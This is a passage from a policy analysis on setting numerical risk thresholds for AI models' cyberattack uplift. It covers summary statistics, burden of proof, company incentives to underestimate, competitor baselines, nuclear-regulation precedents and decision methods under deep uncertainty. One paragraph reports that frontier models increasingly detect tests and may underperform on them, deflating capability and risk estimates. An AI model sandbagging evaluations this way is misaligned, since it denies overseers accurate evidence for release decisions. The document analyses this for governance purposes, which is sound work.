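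A regulator could defend using any of these summaries. The true rate is equally likely to be above or below the median, but the median doesn't reflect how far above it the rate might be. The mean does, and for rates this low it is close to the probability that the model will lead to such an attack in the coming year. However, the top 5% of the distribution contributes about 40% of the mean for the narrow estimate and about two-thirds for the wide one, so the mean depends heavily on the extreme values that experts find hardest to judge. The 95th percentile is the most cautious of the three, but a harmless model could fail this test because the data are poor.

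The rule must also specify how much confidence is needed and who bears the burden of proof. With the narrow estimate, the company can be 80% confident that the rate is below the limit. If the company has to show this with 95% confidence, it can't release the model. If the regulator has to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above the limit, the release goes ahead on the same evidence.

Koessler and colleagues describe the decision as a trade-off between blocking some acceptable models under a strict rule and releasing some unacceptable ones under a lenient rule. They recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse. The European code of practice also requires a margin, to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often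 leave the margin out.

A fixed margin would ignore how uncertain the estimate is. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.01, a company needs a median estimate no higher than 0.001 if its 95th percentile is ten times the median, or about 0.0003 if it is 30 times the median. Requiring this confidence encourages the company to gather better evidence, but also to report a narrower range than it should.

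### Why observation can't settle the question

If the regulator allowed the release and counted the attacks, it would need about 3/0.01 = 300 years without one to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit of 0.01 a year. At a rate of 0.01, the chance of seeing no attacks in 300 years is about 5%. A single attack during that time would extend the wait to about 470 years.

An analyst starting from the narrow estimate would need only about a century, because she already thought the model probably met the limit. Five years without an attack would lower her probability that the rate is too high only from 20% to 18%, but an attack in the first year would raise it to about 70%. The most informative evidence would therefore come after the damage, and only if investigators could show that the model had caused it.

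Counting smaller attacks would give faster results but would require an assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. If the AI model added one attack a year costing more than $10 million, a tail exponent of 0.9 would imply 0.016 additional attacks a year above $1 billion, and the model would exceed the threshold. With an exponent of 1.5, the figure would be 0.001 and the model would stay below the threshold.

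### The case for risk thresholds since 2024

Koessler and colleagues proposed that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability level at which an AI system would exceed that risk, and set a capability threshold there. Because the estimates are unreliable, they wanted risk thresholds to inform these decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite a high risk estimate if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate.

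Their main argument for risk thresholds was that these thresholds concern harm itself, whereas a threshold on computing power or ability may flag harmless models and miss harmful ones. Later events have strengthened this argument. Attackers using ARTEX relied mostly on cheap Chinese models, which a threshold for the most advanced hacking ability would probably not have covered. OpenAI's Critical label also applies to GPT-6 Astra both with and without its safeguards, although the risks are very different.

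They also argued that risk thresholds help companies spend consistently on safety, because different dangers can be compared in dollars or deaths. They conceded that estimates could do this without thresholds. Estimates are not yet good enough to guide spending this way, since SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on the same ransomware scenario. Ziosi and colleagues cite warnings that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

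Another argument was that a risk threshold makes a company act on its estimates rather than just record them. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests that a capability threshold can also make a company act, because OpenAI paused some of its work without publishing any probability of harm. But without a published maximum acceptable risk, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its risk estimates ever change a decision.

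Setting a limit in advance should also stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The dispute over whether the Hugging Face break-in showed Critical capability illustrates how much room a verbal definition leaves for interpretation. A numerical limit would leave some room too. In the invented example, a company that could choose its summary statistic after seeing the results would choose the median. The rule would therefore have to fix the summary statistic and the required confidence along with the limit.

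The last argument for a limit on harm was that it would stay useful as the technology changes, because it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards and companies can look for cheaper or better ones. Capability tests have become outdated quickly, and Zero Energy lasted less than a year. A dollar limit would have outlasted it, but analysts would have had to redo the estimate they compared with the limit. Koessler and colleagues add that checking compliance would take a lot of expertise and might require regulators to make their own estimates.

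### The objections

Koessler and colleagues thought the most important objection was that the risk is hard to estimate. Two more years of work have produced better tests and the first detailed risk models, but no validated estimate of yearly harm. Koessler and colleagues also pointed out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Britain has since brought some of this knowledge together in Zero Energy, which AISI built with the NCSC. Even so, the NCSC's deputy technology chief could not say what share of British networks the newest models could break into.

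A second objection was that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose technology, or fairly hold its developer responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues replied that regulators can define which effects count. They thought a limit would be most justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable. This scope would make the limit easier to apply, but it would exclude most of the AI-enabled crime recorded so far, which consists of many smaller attacks. It might also exclude attacks that use ARTEX, because another developer built it on top of existing models.

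Setting the limit also requires value judgements, such as how much more weight to give one huge disaster than many small ones. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators have more legitimacy to make them because the harm falls on people outside the companies.

They cite a Dutch nuclear rule that sets the acceptable probability of 10 × N deaths at 10⁻⁵/N² a year, so an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten. Applied to money, the same rule would turn a limit of 0.01 attacks a year above $1 billion into 0.0001 above $10 billion. If losses had a tail exponent of 1.5, a model that just met the $1 billion limit would have about three times the attack rate allowed above $10 billion. Setting stricter limits for larger losses would therefore make the decision depend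 more on the losses that analysts know least about.

### Incentives to underestimate

When a company has a risk threshold, it knows in advance what estimate it needs. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that this gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes those estimates easy to defend. A company could recruit experts who put little weight on hacking tests, report too narrow a range, or split one risk into several and compare each with the full threshold. It could also commission several estimates and report only the lowest. If five independent estimates each had a 30% chance of falling below the threshold, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

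Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders with different views. Regulators could also require a different assessor for each step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to aim for a particular overall estimate. However, the chance of success at one step depends on which victims the attacker has already succeeded against in earlier steps, and an assessor who sees only one step may not allow for this. Regulators could also make companies register their method and choice of experts in advance and publish every estimate. This would prevent companies from trying several methods or panels and reporting only the most favourable result, though a company could still register a panel of experts who are sceptical of the risk.

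Capability tests can also be biased, since a company can give a model poor tools or too few attempts. But an outside laboratory can repeat a test, as AISI and Irregular did with Astra, whereas nobody can rerun a year of crime with and without a model. The incentive to bias results is therefore a more serious problem for risk thresholds than for capability thresholds.

The AI model being assessed may also affect the result. MIRI, an American non-profit that studies catastrophic AI risk, points out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that in mature industries the system under assessment can't actively subvert the assessment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. If a model performs worse when it detects a test, both its capability score and any risk estimate derived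 from that score will be too low.

### Comparing each model with its rivals

Even an honest company can get a low estimate of marginal risk because of the baseline it chooses. SaferAI used a fixed baseline, a world where attackers make no significant use of AI. Many others compare a model with whatever is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models. Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense for a single release, because withholding it does little good if criminals already have one just as useful.

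Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. To justify weakening its safeguards on these grounds, a company would have to show that a competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that weakening its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. However, companies usually have poor information about their competitors' models and safeguards.

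For misuse, total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The ARTEX attacks suggest that some criminals do find models with weak guardrails. But other attackers stole access to commercial models even though free ones were available, so the commercial models evidently had some value to them. A company therefore can't assume that a competitor's weak safeguards make its own safeguards pointless.

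*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how, over the long term, each model can appear to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. If each release is allowed to raise expected losses by 5% over the previous level, 20 releases can multiply them by 2.7 and 50 releases by 11. Raman and colleagues warn of this exponential growth when existing models serve as the baseline. If the limit is instead a fixed absolute increase per release, the total can still grow, but only linearly.

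Williams and colleagues note that standards could also fall suddenly, if one company dropped its safeguards and the others followed. They contrast this with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This requirement prevents the decline that comparison with the least careful competitor allows.

Marginal risk sometimes gives a plainly wrong answer. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and criminals could use either one for the same attacks. Criminals who used one model would otherwise have used the other, so each company can say that its own release added no risk. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway,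 but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

A fixed baseline avoids these problems, but once the total risk exceeds the limit, every later model fails, even one that adds almost nothing, and no company can undo its competitors' releases. A regulator could use both measures, judging each release by the risk it adds and acting across the industry when the total gets too high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers say which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

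### Adding up the risk from many models

To keep the total below 0.01 attacks a year, a regulator would have to divide this allowance among the models. With 20 comparable models, an equal share would be 0.0005 attacks a year, and confirming that one model stayed within its share would take about 6,000 years without an attack. Equal shares would also treat a model with a thousand users the same as one with a billion, while shares based on use would give most of the allowance to the largest companies.

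Adding medians across models can lead a regulator to underestimate the total, which is a practical reason to use means. Suppose ten models each have an estimate shaped like the narrow one but a tenth of the size, with a median of 0.0003 and a mean of 0.0008. The means add up to 0.008. The medians add up to 0.003, but if the errors are independent, the median of the total is roughly 0.006, because one or two of the ten rates will probably turn out to be much higher than expected.

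Adding up the risk from each model can give the wrong total. If a gang would carry out the same attack with any of ten models, the sum counts that attack ten times. The sum could also be too low if criminals can do more by combining models. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, and that methods for combining them are often missing or implicit. They also consider it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

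### Defensive benefits

Koessler and colleagues would set a higher risk limit for a more useful technology. Cybersecurity complicates this because one of the benefits is fewer successful attacks, which analysts can measure in the same units as the harm. If a model helps criminals carry out an extra 0.004 attacks a year that each cause a billion dollars of harm, but helps software makers prevent 0.003, the net increase is 0.001. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle that would support this offset, under which a risk may be acceptable if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere.

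The net increase is less certain than either of its parts. If the increase and the reduction each have a standard deviation of 0.003 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.004, four times the net increase. Attackers can also use a flaw before customers install the repair, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer.

A benefit that defenders can get through a restricted programme, such as the one OpenAI planned for Astra, does not justify a public release. The analyst should therefore subtract only the additional attacks that wider access would prevent.

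### How nuclear regulators used uncertain estimates

American nuclear regulators did not originally use accident probabilities. Instead, they chose a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required several layers of protection. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for quantifying the safety of ordinary reactors until the WASH-1400 study of October 1975. That study traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a disaster and estimated their probabilities. SaferAI has modeled its own work on the study.

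WASH-1400 drew intense criticism. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group also concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, giving narrower ranges than the evidence supported. Such an error can change the decision even if the central estimate is right. The NRC rejected part of the study's findings in January 1979.

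Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident developed from seemingly minor failures. WASH-1400 had found that most of the risk came from such failures, although regulators had concentrated on more dramatic ones. The study had been useful for finding the main sources of danger even though its totals were unreliable. SaferAI's risk models might be useful in the same way.

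In May 1979 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals, while accepting that engineering judgement would often be the only or main basis for a decision. Its 1980 trial version gave each goal an upper limit and a lower target. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was ten and the target was two for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee compared these figures with an estimated 10 to 200 deaths from the pollution of a coal plant producing the same amount. It tentatively proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early one. Writing these figures down let other people challenge the value judgements behind them.

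The committee also set a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with great confidence, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events can disable several systems at once. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt, if one occurred, would release a large amount of radioactive material.

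The NRC adopted a policy with numerical goals in 1983 and a final version in 1986. The final version specified that analysts should compare mean estimates with the goals, which settled which summary statistic to use. The NRC says the policy was not a regulation. It mainly influenced how the agency decided whether existing plants needed improvements and how it used risk estimates in other guidance. NRC (1995) lists several rules and policies based "in part" on such estimates. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) examines how risk estimates complement the older approach and support its layers of protection. This use of risk estimates is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. The final goals came 11 years after the first estimates.

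### Which conditions apply to attackers

Some of these practices would work for cyber risk. An AI regulator could set an upper limit and a lower target, and could put separate limits on the failure of safeguards and on the harm that follows. Developers can test safeguards far more easily than they can count rare disasters. If unrestricted access to a model would add 0.05 attacks a year and its safeguards stop nine attackers out of ten, the model adds about 0.005 attacks a year. The attackers who get through are probably more skilled or persistent than the rest, but this calculation treats them as typical.

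Nuclear analysts also have better data. If meltdowns were the only evidence, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without one to support the goal of less than one per 10,000 reactor-years. But pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and analysts can use those to estimate the meltdown rate. Cyber analysts can use click rates, patching times and safeguard tests in a similar way. They have no comparable data on how many people will decide to attack, however, and AI models change faster than reactors.

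Cyberattacks also differ from equipment failures because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 100 companies each have an independent 1% chance of leaving a serious flaw open on a given day. An attacker who picks one company at random has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, while one whose AI agents can check all 100 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one vulnerable company. Improving the average company's defences may do little to stop the second attacker, who needs only one company with weak defences.

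The NRC states that its reactor safety goals do not address sabotage. Experience with them therefore provides no evidence on whether a numerical limit can control the risk from people trying to defeat the safeguards.

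## Choosing safeguards when no probability can be trusted

A company with a finished AI model has to decide what to do with it, even if nobody can say how likely it is to cause harm. Economists, engineers and climate planners have developed several methods for choosing under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on how actions lead to outcomes or how likely those outcomes are. These methods require different inputs and sometimes lead to different choices.

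An invented example shows how they work. A company can release an AI model openly, restrict it to users it has checked, or withhold it. The model's uplift to attackers will turn out to be either low or high. The costs below, in billions of dollars, include both the damage from attacks and the benefits that legitimate users lose.

| | Low uplift | High uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 50 |
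| Restricted access | 2 | 12 |
| Withholding | 8 | 8 |

If p is the probability of high uplift, the expected loss is 50p for open release, 2 + 10p for restricted access and 8 for withholding. Open release has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.05, restricted access when p is between 0.05 and 0.6, and withholding when p is above 0.6. An analyst who couldn't justify choosing 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4 might still be able to justify the claim that p lies between 0.05 and 0.6, which is enough to choose restricted access.

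### Probability intervals and boxes

Under Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities (1991), an analyst states the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows, and prefers one option to another if its expected cost is lower at every probability in that range. If experts put p between 0.1 and 0.5, restricted access is preferable to both alternatives.

The comparison has to use the same probability, p, for both options. Over that range of p, open release has an expected cost of $5 billion to $25 billion, and restricted access has an expected cost of $3 billion to $7 billion. Restricted access has the lower expected cost at every value of p in the range, even though the two cost ranges overlap.

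If the experts' range is 0.02 to 0.5, open release has the lowest expected cost at the bottom of the range, and the method can't choose between open release and restricted access. The analyst then needs better evidence or an extra rule, such as picking the option with the lowest expected cost at the least favourable probability. For this range, that rule selects restricted access, with an expected cost of $7 billion, but it would select withholding if the range extended to 0.8. The choice therefore depends on the ends of the range, and experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

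A probability box, which the risk analyst Scott Ferson did much to develop, applies the same idea to a whole distribution of losses. The analyst draws an upper and a lower curve for the exceedance probability, and the true curve may lie anywhere between them. For the model that adds one attack a year above $10 million, tail exponents from 0.9 to 1.5 imply between 0.001 and 0.016 added attacks a year above $1 billion. The model passes a limit of 0.02 a year, but the result for a limit of 0.01 is undecided because 0.01 falls inside the box.

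Probability boxes can become too wide to be useful when an analyst multiplies many uncertain quantities. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, multiplying the lowest plausible values for each step gives a success rate of 0.1%, and multiplying the highest gives 43%. A simulation gives a narrower range because it assumes that nine low values are unlikely to occur together. An analyst who doesn't know how the errors are related can't justify that assumption.

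### Worst-case choice

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes in the example are $50 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion, so the company picks the option whose worst outcome is $8 billion, which is to withhold the model.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine climate and economics, calls this approach often too conservative. 

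In the example, the company would withhold the model even if the chance of high uplift were one in 1,000, which would make the expected cost of open release only $50 million.

The worst-case rule isn't reliably cautious, because its result depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst adds a future in which uplift is high and criminals steal the model from the company. In that future, open release still costs $50 billion, but restricted access costs $52 billion and withholding costs $58 billion, because the company loses the benefits of release without preventing the damage. An analyst following the rule would then choose open release.

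### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage's rule compares each option's loss in each possible future with the loss from the best option for that future. The difference is the option's regret, and the analyst picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Regret if uplift is low | Regret if uplift is high | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Restricted access | 2 | 4 | 4 |
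| Withholding | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Restricted access is the best choice under this rule, and remains so if the analyst adds the theft scenario. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), Iverson applied the rule to climate policy in 2012. The uncertain quantities included how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how much damage warming does.

One weakness of the rule is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even if nobody chooses the new one. Suppose the company could also withhold the model and pay for emergency repairs to vulnerable software. This would have a net cost of $15 billion if uplift is low, but only $1 billion if uplift is high, because the repairs also prevent attacks that use other models. The maximum regret of restricted access then rises to $11 billion, while the maximum regret of withholding stays at $8 billion.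 The rule now recommends withholding without repairs, even though the new option ranks third, with a maximum regret of $15 billion.

### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis to find how wrong an estimate can be before a decision stops giving an adequate result. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* lists engineering, conservation, medicine and homeland security among the fields where researchers have explored using the method.

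The analyst supplies a best estimate and a requirement. Adapted to the release example, with an estimate p̃ and a maximum acceptable expected cost c, the robustness of an option d is:

α*(d) = max {α : cost(d, p) ≤ c for every p within α of p̃}

Suppose the estimate of p is 0.1 and the company will accept an expected cost of up to $6 billion. Open release meets this requirement until p reaches 0.12, so its robustness is 0.02. Restricted access meets it until p reaches 0.4, so its robustness is 0.3. Withholding never meets it. But if the company would accept up to $8 billion, withholding would meet the requirement at any probability and become the most robust option.

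The calculation also shows how much more expected cost a company must accept to allow for error in its probability estimate. At the estimate of 0.1, restricted access has an expected cost of $3 billion. If the company will accept no more than that, the true probability cannot be higher than the estimate. Each extra $1 billion it accepts allows the true probability to be 0.1 higher.

In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) argues that the method is unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it searches outwards from one estimate and stops at the first failure. Under deep uncertainty, there is no reason to think the true value is near the estimate.

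Suppose, for example, that an analyst's best guess is that 100 gangs will use a model. One safeguard works if the number is between 50 and 150 and fails otherwise. Another fails only between 140 and 160, because the company's reviewers fall behind at that level and the company calls in more staff only above 160. Under info-gap analysis, the first safeguard is better because it tolerates an error of 50 gangs instead of 40, even though only the second would work if 1,000 gangs used the model.

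Sniedovich also argues that info-gap analysis is a form of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim maintains that it differs because the analyst doesn't need to know the worst case. Both descriptions fit, because the formula uses the worst result within a distance α of the starting estimate but doesn't fix α in advance. The objection about the starting estimate matters more in practice. Ben-Haim (2012) argues that robust decisions are sometimes also likely to succeed, but analysts can't assume this when the estimate is little more than a guess.

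### Robust decision making

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a broader search called robust decision making. Analysts test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assigning probabilities to them, and look for options that do reasonably well in most. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains that analysts also look for clusters of futures in which an option fails, then use these to design better options and test again.

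A small version of the release example has 36 futures. The damage from open release is $0, $10 billion, $50 billion or $250 billion. Under restricted access, 5%, 20% or 50% of that damage still occurs. Withholding costs $4 billion, $8 billion or $16 billion in lost benefits, and restricted access costs a quarter as much in lost benefits. An option passes in a future if it costs at most $5 billion more than the best option in that future.

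| | Passes in all 36 futures | Passes in the 27 futures without $250 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 12 | 12 |
| Restricted access | 24 | 23 |
| Withholding | 25 | 16 |

Withholding is slightly ahead of restricted access across all 36 futures, but restricted access is clearly ahead if the analyst leaves out the most damaging ones. Counting the futures in which each option passes gives every future the same weight, so whoever chooses the futures can influence the result as much as someone who chooses probabilities.

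Restricted access fails in 12 futures, and the pattern of these failures is more informative than their number. In ten of them, open release would cause at least $50 billion of damage, and at least 20% of that damage would still occur under restricted access. The company could respond by strengthening its checks on users, or by preparing to withdraw access if too many criminals get through. It would then test the improved option in the same futures.

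An early RAND climate study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither across 1,611 futures, each of which reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Combining taxes and subsidies was the most robust option. More recently, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used several climate-economy models without assigning them probabilities, and linked robustness to faster cuts in emissions.

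### Stress tests

A stress test uses a few severe scenarios instead of thousands of possible futures. The company shows what would happen to its safeguards in each scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. A cyber stress test might assume that thieves copy the model, that its monitoring fails for a week, or that attackers find a flaw in software used by 100,000 firms.

Stress tests work well for finding weaknesses that a company can repair. If monitoring could fail for a week without anyone noticing, the company needs an alarm, whether the probability of that failure is 1% or 10%. Stress tests are less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because almost any safeguard looks worthwhile in a scenario that assumes disaster.

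*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that existing company policies lack plans for scenarios that cross categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures. It proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For instance, a company might be counting on a cloud provider to shut down an account within an hour when the provider's own plan allows a day.

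### Adaptive pathways and triggers

A company can choose one option now and change it later. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways for decisions such as how to manage water in the Rhine delta. Planners work out what conditions would make each measure inadequate and which measures could replace it. They then compare sequences of measures, including the cost of switching, and choose signs to watch for.

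In the release example, the company could start with restricted access, open the model up if uplift proves low, and withdraw it if uplift proves high. Starting with open release would rule out most of these options, because a company can't recall model files that people have already downloaded. The original table of costs leaves out this advantage of restricted access.

The trigger for strengthening safeguards has to come early enough for the company to build them in time. Suppose restricted access stops being adequate at 100 confirmed break-ins a month, the number is doubling every four months, and stronger safeguards take six months to build. Break-ins will rise 2.8-fold during the work, so the company has to start at about 35 a month. If reports also arrive three months late, it has to start when the reported number reaches about 21 a month.

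An error in the estimated growth rate can make the trigger useless. If break-ins double every two months instead of every four, a company that starts work at 35 a month will have about 280 a month by the time it finishes. AISI's revised estimates for cyber capability suggest that errors of this size are possible.

An early trigger also causes more false alarms. Suppose a model normally leads to 20 break-ins a quarter and the trigger is set at 30. The count will reach 30 or more by chance in about 2% of quarters, which means a roughly 16% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. If the true rate rises to 30, the trigger has only about an even chance of firing in the first quarter. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. He adds that the indicators need continuous funding, or monitoring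 turns into occasional check-ins.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal, notes that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a warning sign may become visible only when it is already time to react. A state that has stolen a model, for instance, is unlikely to reveal the theft before using the model. The company needs safeguards against such threats in place beforehand.

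### Which measurement would change the choice

More evidence is valuable only if some possible result would change the decision. In the release example, if p is 0.3, restricted access has the lowest expected cost, at $5 billion. If the company could find out for certain whether uplift was high, it would release the model openly when uplift was low and withhold it when uplift was high, which would lower the expected cost to $2.4 billion. Measuring uplift can therefore be worth at most $2.6 billion.

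A real test would be worth less and possibly nothing. Suppose a model with high uplift passes a hacking test 80% of the time and one with low uplift passes 30% of the time. If p starts at 0.3, Bayes' theorem raises it to 0.53 after a pass and lowers it to 0.11 after a failure. Restricted access has the lowest expected loss at both probabilities, so the company would choose it whatever the result. The test could change the decision only if p started below about 0.16 or above about 0.36.

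A more accurate test, which 90% of high-uplift models and 5% of low-uplift models pass, would change the decision. The company would withhold the model after a pass and release it openly after a failure. This would reduce the expected cost to about $3.9 billion, so the test would be worth about $1.1 billion.

The same reasoning works with a range of probabilities. If p is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, restricted access is the cheapest option as long as less than 24% of the potential damage gets past the restrictions. The example assumes 20%, so a small error in that figure could change which option is cheapest. Measuring the safeguards more precisely may therefore be more useful than another test of uplift.

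If attackers succeeded in 20 of 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 13% to 29%, which is too wide to decide the choice. With 100 successes in 500 trials, it would be about 17% to 24%, which is just narrow enough. Using either interval to choose assumes that the success rate in trials matches the share of damage that gets through, which the company would have to check separately.

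Jackson and colleagues suggest varying the inputs of a Bayesian network to see which ones most affect the final risk. This is a good way to find candidates for measurement, but an input can greatly affect the estimated loss without changing the decision. For instance, a company that had already ruled out open release for other reasons might not need to know whether the damage from it would be $50 billion or $500 billion.

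### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

The British rule of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable can require a safeguard that costs more than its expected benefit, as long as the cost isn't grossly disproportionate. The exact probability therefore matters less.

Suppose better monitoring would cost $0.5 billion and prevent $3 billion of damage if uplift is high, which has probability p. Its expected benefit is $3p billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would require it only if p is above about 0.17. If a regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the expected benefit, the company has to install the monitoring whenever p is above about 0.06. Experts who disagree about whether p is 0.1 or 0.5 can agree that this rule requires the monitoring.

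Applying the rule still requires some idea of the probability, and someone has to choose the multiple. Koessler and colleagues report criticisms that the rule is vague, leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. They also describe a simpler standard, under which a risk is acceptable if the operator uses the best available technology. A regulator could apply that standard to AI without estimating a probability, by comparing a company's safeguards with the best in the industry. But a company could meet the standard even if the best available safeguards were inadequate.

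### Applications to cyber risk and AI

These methods have few real applications to cyber risk, and even fewer to AI. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) examined how uncertain risk estimates affect a smaller firm's choice of defences. It combined game theory, which represents the attacker's choices, with a method for picking the best set of defences within a budget. The paper is a useful precedent for individual firms, but it doesn't address whether a developer should release an AI model.

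Work on AI policy consists mainly of proposals. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) discusses the need for adaptive policy in New Zealand. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for applying methods for deep uncertainty to advanced AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating tens of thousands of futures to test policies, and its author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance.

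No track record therefore shows that any of these methods leads to better decisions about releasing AI models. The climate and water studies show that analysts can apply them to complicated problems, but attackers, unlike rivers, deliberately look for weak points in a defense. A cyber version would need to include futures in which attackers respond to each safeguard.

### A threshold written for deep uncertainty

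A regulator could use these methods to write a threshold that doesn't depend on an estimated probability of harm. An invented version might have four parts:

| Part | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| Severity limit with a margin | Estimated attack damage stays below $5 billion in every scenario on the regulator's list, half the true limit of $10 billion |
| Warning signs | The company tightens access if outside testers get past its safeguards in more than 10% of trials, or if investigators link 20 break-ins to the model in a quarter |
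| Expiry date | Each assessment lapses after six months, or earlier if a new tool substantially improves the model's results |
| Default action | If an assessment is missing or out of date, the company may not give any new users access |

In the release example, restricted access still allows $10 billion of damage when uplift is high. The company would have to halve that damage to meet the limit with the required margin. A regulator might require a margin larger than a factor of two for an open release or for attacks that could kill people, because the harm would be harder to reverse.

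The warning signs are a precaution in case the scenarios were wrong. Mengesha finds that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already contain clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards. He proposes adding external measures of harm to society and having companies disclose both their triggers and their planned responses. A company could still ignore its plan, so he suggests that it post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act.

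Publishing the triggers might also help companies cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When the players didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI companies that disagree about where danger begins may underinvest in safety for the same reason. An agreed trigger would give them a common point at which to act, even if nobody could prove it was the right one.

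An expiry date prevents a company from relying on an assessment that was sound when it was written but is now out of date. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year. A six-month limit would be too long if progress sped up again, so under the invented rule an assessment can also expire early when a new tool appears.

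The default action determines who is worse off when evidence is missing. A company gains by not testing if it may release a model until someone proves it dangerous, but it has a reason to test promptly if it can't add users without a current assessment. Restricted access is a reasonable default in the example because it has the smallest maximum regret. Withholding the model would be safer where even a few determined users could cause irreversible harm.

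### Caution and hidden judgements

Rules that focus on bad outcomes can be too cautious, particularly when a safeguard also hurts defenders. The example assumes that withholding costs $8 billion whether uplift is low or high. But defenders may need the model most if uplift is high, because criminals could have a comparable open-weight model within months. If withholding cost $13 billion in that case, restricted access would be the best choice even under the worst-case rule.

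A choice made without stated probabilities still involves judgements about them. Withholding the model has a lower expected cost than restricting access only if p is above 0.6. A company that withholds it while claiming no view about p is either acting as if high uplift were likely or giving extra weight to large losses. Either could be defensible, but the company should say which it is doing.

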